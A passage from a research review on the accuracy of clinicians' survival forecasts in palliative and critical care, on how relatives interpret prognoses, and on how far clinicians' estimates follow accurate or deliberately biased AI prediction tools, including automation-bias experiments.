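*A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) groups 42 studies by the kind of forecast clinicians gave. When clinicians chose from a list of survival periods, the proportion of correct choices ranged from 23% to 78%. When clinicians named a length of time, the reviewers compared the median forecast with the median survival. Clinicians gave probabilities in only four studies. The review reports AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.78 for three of these, but AUROCs don't show whether forecasts were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

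The studies differed too much for the reviewers to pool them. They count thirteen overestimates and five underestimates among the comparisons of median forecasts with median survival, but the underestimates are weak evidence of pessimism. The largest, 86 days, comes from a study for which the review lists a median forecast of 25 days and a median survival of 111 days, yet elsewhere the review describes that study's oncologists as overly optimistic. The contradiction would be explained if someone had copied a forecast in weeks as days. Three of the other four underestimates were of six days or less.

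Stone, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, analysed data from PiPS2, a study of 1,833 patients in England and Wales with incurable cancer who had recently come under palliative care. A doctor and a nurse jointly predicted whether each patient would live for "days" (under two weeks), "weeks" (two to seven weeks) or "months" (two months or more). They were right about 62% of patients. They were too optimistic about 503 patients and too pessimistic about 194, so their errors leaned towards optimism, as in the Chicago study.

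The doctors and nurses also gave separate probabilities that each patient would survive to certain dates, and here the optimism disappeared. Converted into deaths, the doctors' averages look like this:

| Days from forecast | Doctors' average probability of death | Patients who died | Observed/expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.4% | 5.9% | 0.63 |
| 7 | 16.8% | 13.7% | 0.82 |
| 15 | 26.9% | 25.0% | 0.93 |
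| 30 | 41.8% | 39.7% | 0.95 |
| 60 | 56.9% | 56.8% | 1.00 |

On average, the doctors were almost exactly right at 60 days and somewhat too pessimistic about the first week, and the nurses' averages were similar. Stone and colleagues call the averages "remarkably accurate" but warn that they may reflect the wisdom of crowds and reveal little about the accuracy of forecasts for individual patients.

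The two results can both be true, because a clinician who must choose a category cannot express a risk below 50%. Suppose each of 100 patients has a 25% chance of dying within two weeks, and the clinician knows this. Each patient will most likely live longer, so the clinician never chooses "days". When 25 of them die, all 25 forecasts count as too optimistic, even though the clinician's beliefs were unbiased. Something like this probably happened in PiPS2, where clinicians put 188 patients in the "days" category and 405 died within that time. The fair comparison for a tool that gives probabilities is therefore with clinicians' own probabilities, not their forecasts of weeks or months.

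Two other large studies that asked for probabilities found pessimism. *Comparing clinician estimates versus a statistical tool for predicting risk of death* (Herskovits, Newman and colleagues, 2024) asked clinicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, to estimate each patient's chance of dying within 45 days. The clinicians answered on the first afternoon after the patient's admission. A quarter of the 911 patients died, and the clinicians had overestimated the risk. The hospital's machine-learning model was well calibrated on the same patients and ranked them by risk more accurately, with an AUROC of 0.83 against the clinicians' 0.75.

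The other study, *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality* (2020), covered 17,845 patients who had major surgery. Only 1% died within 30 days. Clinicians predicted more deaths than occurred, though they ranked patients by risk very well (AUROC 0.89). Together with the first rows of the PiPS2 table, this suggests that clinicians tend to overestimate small risks of death. Nobody has tested that directly by varying the time period and the type of patient separately.

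A common screening question can also make clinicians seem pessimistic without showing that they are. Doctors ask themselves whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year. *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care* cites a pooled estimate that only 37% of patients for whom the answer is no die in that time. A doctor can answer no without thinking death is likely, so the survival of the other 63% is not evidence of pessimism.

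### From weeks to a year

Forecasts of survival time are less biased toward optimism for patients who have longer to live. Hoesseini, Offerman and colleagues (2020), in *Physicians' clinical prediction of survival in head and neck cancer patients*, studied 191 patients in Rotterdam who had recently learned that their cancer was incurable. The researchers counted a forecast as correct if the patient's actual survival was within 25% or two weeks of it. Doctors overestimated survival for 59% of patients and underestimated it for 23%.

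The median forecast was 20 weeks whether patients died before, around or after the predicted time. The doctors hardly distinguished between patients, and the correlation between predicted and actual survival was only 0.04. Median survival was 12 weeks. If survival followed an exponential curve with that median, a doctor who predicted 20 weeks for every patient would overestimate survival for 58% of them and underestimate it for 24%, which is almost exactly what happened.

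*Disarming the guarded prognosis* (Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues, 2005), by contrast, found no consistent lean among oncologists in Sydney. For each newly referred patient with incurable cancer, the oncologists estimated the median survival of a group of similar patients. Half of the patients lived at least as long as estimated, and their actual median survival was 12 months. Individual forecasts were still imprecise, with 35% too optimistic and 39% too pessimistic. The oncologists recorded forecasts for only half of the eligible patients, perhaps the more straightforward ones. Stockler and colleagues also note that asking about the individual patient instead of a group might have produced different answers.

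Oncologists at a South Korean hospital leaned toward pessimism. *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) compared eight oncologists' forecasts with the survival of 200 patients and counted a forecast as accurate if it was off by no more than a third of actual survival. The oncologists underestimated survival for 43.5% of patients and overestimated it for 23.0%.

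| Study | Median survival | Too optimistic | Accurate | Too pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christakis and Lamont | 24 days | 63% | 20% | 17% |
| Stone and colleagues (categories) | 45 days | 27% | 62% | 11% |
| Hoesseini and colleagues | 12 weeks | 59% | 18% | 23% |
| Kim and colleagues | 7.6 months | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| Stockler and colleagues | 12 months | 35% | 29% | 39% |

The definitions of accuracy differ, so the columns are not strictly comparable, and the Sydney percentages add up to 103 in the original paper. But within each row, optimistic errors outnumber pessimistic ones by at least two to one in the three groups with the shortest survival, and not in either of the other two. An older study of cancer patients, *Can the Spitzer Quality of Life Index help to reduce prognostic uncertainty* (1990), also found little overall lean over a longer period. Doctors and nurses predicted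 that 41% of patients would die within a year, and 38% did, although about 23% of the individual forecasts were wrong.

Some of this pattern comes from how researchers chose their patients. The Korean study admitted only patients whose oncologists expected them to live less than a year. This rule kept out some of the most optimistic forecasts, such as 18 months for a patient who died after six, but allowed in a patient who was expected to live six months and lived for 18. Without the rule, the pessimism might shrink or vanish.

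Studying only patients who died can make doctors look more optimistic than they are. *Combined Use of Clinician Prediction of Survival and the Palliative Prognostic Index* (2026) reports that among 113 patients with advanced cancer who died in an acute hospital, doctors had expected 61% to live for more than three weeks. Half of the 113 died within about nine days. The forecasts were badly wrong for many of these patients, but the 61% figure can't show which way the doctors leaned overall, because it leaves out everyone who left hospital alive, including those who outlived a pessimistic forecast.

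### Attachment, hope, memory and fear

Doctors often attribute their optimism to their attachment to patients. In a commentary published with the Chicago study, the hospice director Julia Smith described a woman with metastatic breast cancer who came into hospital with stomach bleeding. Smith thought the bleeding was reversible and did not discuss resuscitation because she did not want to frighten the woman. That night the woman went into shock and needed a breathing tube and intensive care. Smith wrote that her desire to be optimistic had prolonged the woman's dying.

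The Chicago data give little support to the idea that attachment makes doctors too optimistic. Each additional year that a doctor had known a patient raised the odds of a pessimistic error, relative to an accurate forecast, by 12%, whereas attachment should have lowered them. Stone and colleagues suggest that the PiPS2 clinicians may have done well partly because two-thirds of them had known the patient for less than a week, but they did not test this. One study in the 2016 review found that accuracy did not depend on how long the clinician had known the patient.

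There is also little evidence that hope makes doctors' own beliefs more optimistic. About three-quarters of the Chicago doctors described themselves as optimists, but they were no more likely than the others to give an optimistic forecast. A wish to protect patients' hope is also a poor explanation for forecasts that doctors gave privately to researchers. Doctors might still need hope for themselves. *Doctors and nurses subjective predictions of 6-month outcome* (2023) found that staff who treated severe brain haemorrhage were optimistic about survival but realistic about disability. The paper suggests that this mixture helps staff cope with stressful work, which is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

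Memory of past cases could make forecasts too optimistic or too pessimistic. Hoesseini and colleagues think the Rotterdam doctors may have relied on an earlier study in which average survival was five months, or about 22 weeks, which is close to their typical forecast of 20 weeks. They attribute the lower median in their own patients, about three months, to differences between the two groups. But part of the gap could come from comparing an average with a median. A few patients live for years and raise the average, so if survival follows an exponential curve, an average of five months corresponds to a median of about three and a half. A doctor who gives every patient the average will therefore be too optimistic about most of them, even if the average is correct.

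A third of the Korean oncologists' patients lived for more than a year, although the oncologists had expected none of them to. Kim and colleagues propose that newer drugs had lengthened survival more than the oncologists expected. If so, the oncologists made the same kind of error as a model trained on outdated death rates. The study has no earlier period for comparison, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

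Kim and colleagues also suggest that oncologists lean toward pessimism because they find overestimating a patient's survival especially distressing. Fear of missing a death might explain the high estimates before surgery and at Memorial Sloan Kettering too. None of these studies measured fear or regret, so this is the least supported of the four explanations.

A simpler possibility is that doctors give too little weight to symptoms. The Korean patients whose survival the oncologists overestimated had reported more pain, breathlessness and loss of appetite than the others when they entered the study. Their median survival was 2.1 months. Sicker patients die sooner, but the oncologists had not lowered their forecasts enough to account for this.

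Experience doesn't reliably make doctors' forecasts more accurate. The most experienced quarter of the Chicago doctors made fewer errors in both directions, but several studies in the 2016 review found no such benefit, and neither did the 2026 hospital study. Greater confidence didn't mean greater accuracy in the Korean study, where 31% of forecasts were accurate when oncologists were at least 70% confident, compared with 35% when they were less sure.

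### What doctors believe and what they tell patients

Doctors may give patients a different forecast from the one they privately hold. Lamont and Christakis (2001), in *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, measured this difference using the cancer patients from the Chicago study. They asked each doctor for a best estimate of the patient's survival. About two minutes and 20 questions later, they asked what the doctor would tell the patient if the patient or family insisted on an estimate.

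Of 300 patients, 37% would have heard their doctor's real survival estimate, 23% would have heard no estimate, and 40% would have heard an estimate that differed from the real one. In 70% of those last cases, the estimate was more hopeful. Doctors were most likely to overstate survival when they expected it to be short. Their private forecasts averaged 81 days for patients who would have heard a more hopeful figure and 128 days for those who would have heard a less hopeful one.

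The median patient lived 26 days. Doctors' median private forecast was 75 days, and the median forecast they would share with patients was 90. Most of the excess, 49 of 64 days, was therefore already in what doctors believed, and the other 15 came from the difference between what they believed and what they would say. That split is approximate because the 90-day figure leaves out patients whose doctors would have given them no forecast. Even a tool that fully corrected a doctor's belief would not necessarily change what the doctor tells the patient.

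The doctors were answering a hypothetical question, and some may have forgotten their first figure. Lamont and Christakis doubt that forgetting explains much, since it should have produced as many gloomier figures as rosier ones. Doctors who were less than 50% confident in their forecast had more than four times the odds of preferring to say nothing rather than give their real estimate. Recordings of consultations also suggest that doctors often say nothing. Stockler and colleagues cite an audit of first appointments with an oncologist, in which only a third of 118 patients with incurable cancer received a numerical estimate.

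### Optimism in patients and relatives

Patients are often more hopeful than their doctors. Lamont and Christakis cite two earlier studies in which about a third of patients with metastatic cancer thought their treatment was meant to cure them. Some of these patients may never have heard a clear prognosis. But Ronald Epstein, who surveyed patients with advanced cancer and their oncologists, says that others hear one and disagree. *Cancer patients and docs disagree about prognosis* (The Hospitalist, 2016) reports that he found the vast majority of patients whose views differed from their doctor's did not know it.

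Researchers have separated misunderstanding from disagreement most carefully in relatives, who decide for patients too ill to decide for themselves. White, Ernecoff and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence of and Factors Related to Discordance About Prognosis*, studied 229 relatives and other decision-makers for 174 patients on ventilators in San Francisco. On the fifth day of ventilation, the doctor and the relative each estimated the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay. The relative also guessed the doctor's answer. For example, if the doctor said 20% and the relative guessed that the doctor would say 40% but personally estimated 70%, misunderstanding accounted for 20 points of the 50-point gap and disagreement for the other 30.

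Relatives' and doctors' estimates differed by at least 20 points in 53% of cases. Relatives were more hopeful than the doctor in 43% and less hopeful in 10%. The researchers could identify the source of the gap in 110 cases. Misunderstanding played a part in 103 of these and disagreement in 72, although the researchers counted a difference of any size. In interviews, 71 relatives explained why they were more hopeful than they believed the doctor was. The most common reasons were that hope would help the patient or themselves (34 relatives), that the patient had strengths the doctor did not know about (24) and religious faith (19).

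The doctors ranked patients by prognosis more accurately than the relatives did (AUROC 0.83 against 0.74). But if the doctors were too pessimistic on average, some of the relatives' extra hope may have been justified.

In *Surrogate Decision Makers' Interpretation of Prognostic Information*, Zier and colleagues (2012) gave 80 relatives of intensive care patients 16 statements about a hypothetical patient and asked what chance of survival each one expressed. The relatives read "90% chance of surviving" correctly, with a median answer of 90%. For "5% chance of surviving", the median was 15%, and a quarter of the answers were 40% or higher. Relatives read some chance of survival even into "he will definitely not survive", and GeriPal, a blog on geriatrics and palliative care, puts the average answer for such grim statements at 25 to 30%.

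Careless answers would tend to raise the readings of 5%, which can be too high by 95 points but too low by only five, but they should also lower the readings of 90%. The readings of 90% were not lowered, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the pattern. The researchers interviewed 15 of the relatives who had shown it and found two main reasons: relatives felt a need to express optimism in the face of bad news, and they believed that a patient could have qualities unknown to the doctor that would lead to a better outcome. GeriPal's reviewer adds that a single mark on a scale cannot show that someone both hopes for survival and knows that death is near.

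Plainer language reduces misunderstanding but not disagreement. In *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis*, Oppenheim, Lee and colleagues (2020) asked 302 relatives of people with severe lung disease to imagine that the person was in intensive care. Each relative watched one of four videos of a doctor who expected the patient to die. In one, the doctor said directly that the patient would most likely not survive. In the other three, he described what happens to similar patients, explained the failing lungs, or turned to the patient's values.

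Relatives who saw an indirect answer thought the doctor was more hopeful than relatives who saw the direct answer did, by about 10 points for two of the indirect answers and 19 for the third. But whichever video they watched, 70 to 79% of relatives gave the patient a better chance than they thought the doctor did, including 75% of those who saw the direct answer.

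## How far do clinicians move their estimates toward the AI's?

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30% chance of dying within six months and then sees that an AI tool gives 50%. The doctor can keep the 30%, adopt the 50% or settle on something in between. Weight on advice is the fraction of that distance that the doctor moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

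A doctor who settles on 40% has moved 10 of the 20 points, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted its figure. The weight is negative if the doctor moved away from the tool's figure.

The weight also determines how much of a tool's bias ends up in the doctor's estimate. Rearranging the formula, with *w* for the weight, gives

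final estimate = (1 − *w*) × first estimate + *w* × AI's estimate

If the AI's estimate is off by *e* points, the final estimate shifts by *w* × *e*. Suppose the correct probability in the example was 60%, but an optimistic bias led the tool to give 50%. An accurate tool would have moved the doctor from 30% to 45% instead of 40%, so half of the tool's ten-point error reached the final estimate. Over many patients, a directional bias shifts the doctors' average estimate by *w* times the tool's average error.

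This multiplication works only if doctors give the tool the same weight when it is badly wrong as when it is right. Suppose a tool's estimates are 20 points too low for half its patients and exactly right for the rest, so its average error is 10 points. If doctors always give it a weight of 0.5, its error lowers their estimates by five points on average. If they give it a weight of 0.1 when it is wrong and 0.9 when it is right, the average weight is still 0.5, but the error lowers their estimates by only one point on average. Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice test whether clinicians give less weight to a tool when it is wrong. Studies of accurate tools can only show how much weight clinicians give a tool they have no particular reason to distrust.

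### Oncologists and a survival range

Kingwell (2020), in *Predicting Complications After Spinal Surgery*, noted that there was little research on how prediction models affect surgeons' own risk estimates. In two later studies, clinicians could see an AI's forecast when they gave their own. One study used written cases, and the other took place during real operations.

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, gave US oncologists three written cases of advanced lung cancer. For each case, the oncologists estimated the patient's life expectancy in months, then saw the case again with one added sentence from a hypothetical algorithm and gave a second estimate. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 33% of a benchmark, which the researchers based on a published index whose survival figures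 they had adjusted after consulting five specialists. Among the 51 oncologists who finished, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 75.8%, but hardly any of them changed their recommendations about palliative care or advance care planning.

The researchers built the algorithm's answers from the benchmark, and any estimate an oncologist picked inside the algorithm's range was bound to count as accurate. For a woman with a benchmark of 21 months, the algorithm's range was 18 to 24 months, and any answer from 14 to 28 months counted as accurate. For a woman with a benchmark of 35 months, the range was 30 to 40 months, and any answer from about 23 to 47 months counted.

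The gain in accuracy therefore measures how far oncologists moved toward the algorithm's estimate. If the algorithm had given the first woman 30 to 36 months, oncologists who moved just as readily would have become less accurate. Some might have rejected that range as too optimistic, but the experiment did not test this because every range it used was centred on the benchmark.

The gain in accuracy also can't be converted into a weight on advice, because the weight needed depends on the first estimate. An oncologist who first gave the woman 30 months needed a weight of only about 0.23 to get down to 28 and count as accurate, while one who started at 60 months needed 0.82. Still, the movement was substantial. When the algorithm gave a range and also compared the patient with the oncologist's other patients, 88.2% of answers were accurate, so the share of inaccurate answers had fallen by about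 three-quarters. Yet across all the cases with an algorithm, oncologists named it as the main influence on their forecast only 19.6% of the time. They may have moved several months toward it while still seeing the tumour's mutations or the patient's fitness as the main reason for their answer.

### Forecasts during surgery

The Perioperative ORACLE trial took place at a hospital in St Louis, where anaesthesia clinicians in a telemedicine centre review the records of patients in surgery elsewhere in the building. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* reports the results for 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians. The researchers randomly assigned each review to be done with or without an AI display. Clinicians rated the patient's risk of death within 30 days and of kidney injury within seven days on a five-point scale from "very low risk" to "very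 high risk". The display gave a probability for each outcome and the factors that contributed most to it, according to the protocol by Fritz, King and colleagues (2022), *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement*.

In *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024), clinicians who saw the display agreed with the AI more often. The trial measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

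| Outcome | Kappa without AI | Kappa with AI | AUROC without AI | AUROC with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| Kidney injury | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.688 | 0.734 |

The display removed about a third of clinicians' disagreement with the AI for death and a little over half for kidney injury. These fractions only loosely indicate weight on advice, because a five-point scale misses small changes and weighted kappa can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

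Neither gain in AUROC was statistically significant, even though the AI had reached AUROCs of 0.91 for death and 0.90 for kidney injury in earlier patients from the same hospital. Clinicians may have kept too much of their own ranking of patients, or the AI may have performed less well during the trial. The trial also can't rule out a useful improvement. Only 98 patients died, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in AUROC for death ran from −0.070 to +0.097, which includes gains larger than 0.07, the smallest change the researchers had decided in advance would matter clinically.

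The trial also cannot show whether clinicians' expectations were too hopeful, because the AUROC measures only how well they ranked patients and a rating such as "high risk" has no fixed probability.

### An AI result and an equally accurate dipstick

In two experiments on diagnosis, clinicians reacted to AI less than its accuracy would justify. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish general practitioners (GPs) six written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The GPs estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated again. The researchers randomly assigned each GP to see results from either a urine dipstick, a test GPs use routinely, or a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's records. They told both groups that the result would be positive for 80% of infected patients (its sensitivity) and negative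 for 60% of uninfected ones (its specificity).

GPs moved their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average after a dipstick result, and by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result. Much of the difference came from GPs who barely responded to the AI. With the AI, 34.1% of GPs changed their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 6.7% with the dipstick. Before the experiment, GPs put the dipstick's sensitivity at 76% and its specificity at 50% on average, slightly below the figures the researchers stated.

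Weight on advice doesn't apply directly here, because a positive or negative result is not a probability that a GP can move toward. But the stated accuracy determines how far each result should move an estimate. A positive result is twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one, so it should double the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as likely, so it should cut the odds to a third. The responses that Huang and colleagues measured imply the following for a GP who starts at 50% and gives that first estimate full weight:

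| Result | Correct new estimate | After a dipstick | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The GPs adjusted their estimates by almost exactly the right amount after a dipstick result. They adjusted nearly as much as they should have after a positive AI result, but only about half as much as they should have after a negative one. In log odds, the two AI results shifted their estimates by the same amount, as if both were equally informative. Huang and colleagues suggest that the GPs had learned in medical training that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, but had no such rule for the AI. This explanation fits better than general caution, because GPs who did use the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as other GPs did to a positive dipstick.

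An accurate tool used this way can produce a directional bias. In a group of patients where half are infected, 60% of the group will get a positive result and 40% a negative one. With the estimates in the table, GPs who used the AI would put the average probability of infection at about 53%, three percentage points too high, even though the tool itself was not biased in either direction.

### Evidence counted twice

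In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays from 324 patients. In some readings the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. By that standard, the AI alone ranked cases better than 78% of the radiologists did.

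When radiologists saw the AI's probability, the average distance between their estimate and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. If they had all moved the same fraction of the way, their weight on advice would have been about 0.18, and a ten-point bias in the AI's probability would have shifted their estimates by roughly two points. On average, seeing the AI's probability did not make them more accurate. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality, but fell when its probability was in the middle of the range. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their estimates.

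Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model in which radiologists add up evidence in log odds:

logit(final estimate) = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × logit(first estimate)

The AI's evidence is the logit of its probability minus the logit of the condition's overall frequency, so an AI probability above that frequency counts as evidence for the condition. Someone who combined two independent sources correctly would have both multipliers equal to 1. The multipliers scale amounts of evidence, so they differ from weights on advice, which scale the distance between two estimates.

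In this model, a radiologist can move away from the AI's figure. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, the radiologist's first estimate is 60%, and the AI gives 40%. Since 40% is well above 20%, the AI's figure counts as further evidence for the condition, and the radiologist raises the estimate to 65%. In the data, too, radiologists on average gave higher estimates with the AI than without it when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%.

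A biased AI would still shift this radiologist's final estimate in the direction of its bias. If the AI gave 30% instead of 40%, the final estimate would be 62% instead of 65%, a shift of about a quarter of the AI's ten-point error. This would happen even though the radiologist moved away from the AI's figure in both cases.

The radiologists' mistake was to treat the AI's probability as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. The Danish GPs did something similar in three further cases, where they saw both an AI result and a dipstick result. The researchers told some of them that the AI result already took the dipstick into account, and repeated this under every dipstick result. Those GPs should have moved their estimates 7.3 points less on average than GPs whose two results were independent, but the two groups moved almost equally far (95% confidence interval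 for the difference: −3.0 to +2.8 points).

Prognostic tools often use facts that the doctor already knows. An oncologist who has shortened a forecast because a patient is losing weight may shorten it again when a tool that also uses weight loss gives a poor prognosis. If doctors did this across many patients, their forecasts would be too gloomy for the sickest and too hopeful for the healthiest. Neither experiment tested prognosis, though. Doctors may be less sure of a survival forecast than of an X-ray reading, which could lead them to rely on a tool more.

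### Before or after the doctor's own forecast

People tend to stay close to the first number they consider, which psychologists call anchoring. Doctors can anchor on their own forecast if they make it before seeing the AI's, or on the AI's if they see that first. Suppose two doctors would each say 30% unaided, the AI says 50%, and each doctor moves 40% of the way from the first number they consider to the second. The doctor who starts at 30% ends at 38%, and the one who starts at 50% ends at 42%. They give the AI's forecast weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so a ten-point upward bias in that forecast would raise the first doctor's estimate by four points and the second's by six.

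To measure weight on advice directly, researchers need the clinician's first estimate, but asking for it may reduce that weight. The oncologists and the GPs all committed to an estimate before they saw the AI's. If a hospital displays a risk score at the top of a patient's record, its doctors may move further toward the AI's estimate than these studies suggest.

*Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* (Rohatgi and Mathur, 2026) attributes the lack of improvement in Perioperative ORACLE to clinicians anchoring on their own predictions. That can't be the whole explanation, because agreement with the AI rose. It is also unclear whether clinicians had recorded predictions to anchor on before they saw the AI's. Fritz and colleagues write that clinicians in the AI group would look at the display before they filled in the form, but they also describe a form that revealed whether a review was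 in the AI group only after clinicians had answered a first set of questions.

Agarwal and colleagues used both arrangements. One group of radiologists read fifty cases without the AI and then again with it, while other groups had access to the AI's probability from the start of a reading. The researchers found no evidence that order affected diagnostic quality. Radiologists moved toward an AI probability that was on the screen, but not toward one they had seen for the same patient at least two weeks earlier, so any anchoring effect had faded by then. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers designed these checks to rule out distortions in their main results. None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians to see a prognosis either before or after making their own.

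### Months, ranks and stated accuracy

The oncologists' gains in accuracy varied widely with the format of the forecast. When the algorithm gave only a range in months, accuracy rose by 27.4 percentage points. When it gave only a rating, such as "poor", that compared the patient's prognosis with those of the oncologist's other patients, accuracy rose by 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. With both, accuracy rose by 33.4 points, but Parikh and colleagues treat comparisons between formats as exploratory.

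A relative forecast also protects doctors from a tool that ranks patients correctly but underestimates everyone's risk of death, because they see only the ranking and not the probabilities. For the same reason, it does little to correct a doctor whose own survival forecasts are too long or too short. If a hospital switches from ranks to probabilities or survival times in months, the tool has more influence, so its calibration matters much more.

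Clinicians also respond to how accurate they believe a tool is. In the Danish experiment's second set of cases, some GPs were told that the AI had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, while others were told 80% and 60%. Positive results moved the first group more. The comparison is confounded, because the first group also had a more accurate dipstick and had not used the AI in the earlier cases. Still, it suggests that a high stated accuracy can lead clinicians to give a tool more weight. The advertised figure for a prognostic tool is often its AUROC, so a high AUROC could lead doctors to rely more on a tool even if it has a strong directional bias.

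How far clinicians move also depends on how confident the individual forecast is. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a probability far from the condition's overall frequency is strong evidence, so it moves radiologists a long way even though the multiplier stays at 0.26. An overconfident tool therefore has more influence than its accuracy justifies. Showing the uncertainty around a forecast might limit this, but most clinicians in the focus groups for Perioperative ORACLE said that confidence intervals would be overwhelming. The display showed a single probability for each outcome, such as a 4.5% chance of kidney injury.

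### Experience and familiarity

Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data in which neither a radiologist's experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted the effect of AI assistance. They also cite a 2026 finding that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy benefited more from AI assistance. These results concern accuracy and don't show how far radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's, since a radiologist can move a long way without becoming more accurate.

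The Danish experiment, which examined changes in GPs' estimates directly, found that those who used the AI's results did not differ systematically from the others in age, sex or familiarity with generative AI. They were more likely to work in clinics that used email and video consultations heavily. When asked what had influenced them, they more often mentioned the AI's accuracy or its access to data they lacked. GPs who ignored the AI more often said that they distrusted it or could not see how it reached its results. None mentioned legal liability, perhaps because Denmark compensates injured patients without holding individual doctors responsible.

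Because doctors differ in this way, an average weight can hide which patients a tool's bias affects most. If every doctor in a hospital gives the tool's figure a weight of 0.3, a ten-point bias shifts every estimate by three points. If three doctors in ten adopt the figure fully and the other seven ignore it, the average shift is the same, but the estimates for the first three doctors' patients shift by the full ten points.

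## Do clinicians notice and correct a biased tool?

Clinicians would keep much of a tool's bias out of their own estimates if they gave it less weight whenever it was wrong, but to do that they have to notice the errors. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a clinician acts on wrong advice, for example by stopping treatment because a pessimistic tool gave a patient little chance of survival. In an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because the machine gave no warning, for example by putting off a serious-illness conversation because an optimistic tool didn't flag that the patient was dying.

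Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both errors in 120 Australian medical students. Each student used a simulated prescribing system for nine invented patients, and every patient's list included one medicine dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the system displayed an alert about the dangerous medicine. For another three, it had no alerts. For the remaining three, it displayed an alert about a safe medicine but not about the dangerous one.

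| Alerts | Students missed the dangerous medicine | Students withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

The students did much worse with a faulty system than with no system, even though the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the software's built-in drug reference, which contained the right answer.

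### A bias built in on purpose

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known experiment with a deliberately biased medical AI in JAMA. They showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were asked for a diagnosis rather than a prognosis. They judged whether each patient's respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or some combination of these. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard AI model and three with a systematically biased one. The AI gave each diagnosis a score from 0 to 100.

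The trial's registry record, which the website Syfrah reproduces, sets out how the researchers built in the bias. Each clinician encountered one of three biased models:

- The heart failure model always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- The pneumonia model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over.
- The COPD model always gave a high likelihood of COPD when the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

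The scores for the other two diagnoses stayed standard. The error was therefore always towards disease and affected only some patients. A prognostic tool that was too pessimistic only about the very old would have a similar bias.

Without AI, 73.0% of the clinicians' diagnoses were correct. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). The Hospitalist reports that the drop came mainly from lower specificity. Clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have, which was also the direction of the AI's errors.

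Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation for each score above 50, a heatmap on the X-ray marking the areas that had influenced the score most. The researchers had trained the "pneumonia" model to predict age, and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of its heatmaps highlighting bones instead of the lungs. Jabbour said in an interview that the team had meant such explanations to be obviously wrong and expected clinicians to notice. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with heatmaps. This was 2.3 points less than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) is compatible with anything from slight harm to a useful benefit.

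Many participants may not have been looking for this kind of fault. According to the registry record on Syfrah, they did not know which type of model they were seeing. They also had to work out for themselves that a highlighted collarbone meant the model was responding to age.

An explanation would probably help even less against a prognostic tool whose forecasts are wrong on average. These tools often list the factors behind a forecast, such as age or weight loss. A doctor might notice that the list leaves out a patient's heart failure. But if the tool is too pessimistic because it was trained on outdated death rates, every factor on the list can be relevant and correctly ranked while the predicted probability of death is still too high.

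### When the AI withholds its prediction

Developers could try to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three diagnoses, but looked at treatment decisions. Some clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. Others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The researchers could identify the wrong predictions because they already knew the diagnoses, and they also withheld a few correct ones to make the test more realistic. These results cover only the conditions with predictions that the researchers had marked for withholding:

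| Measure | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
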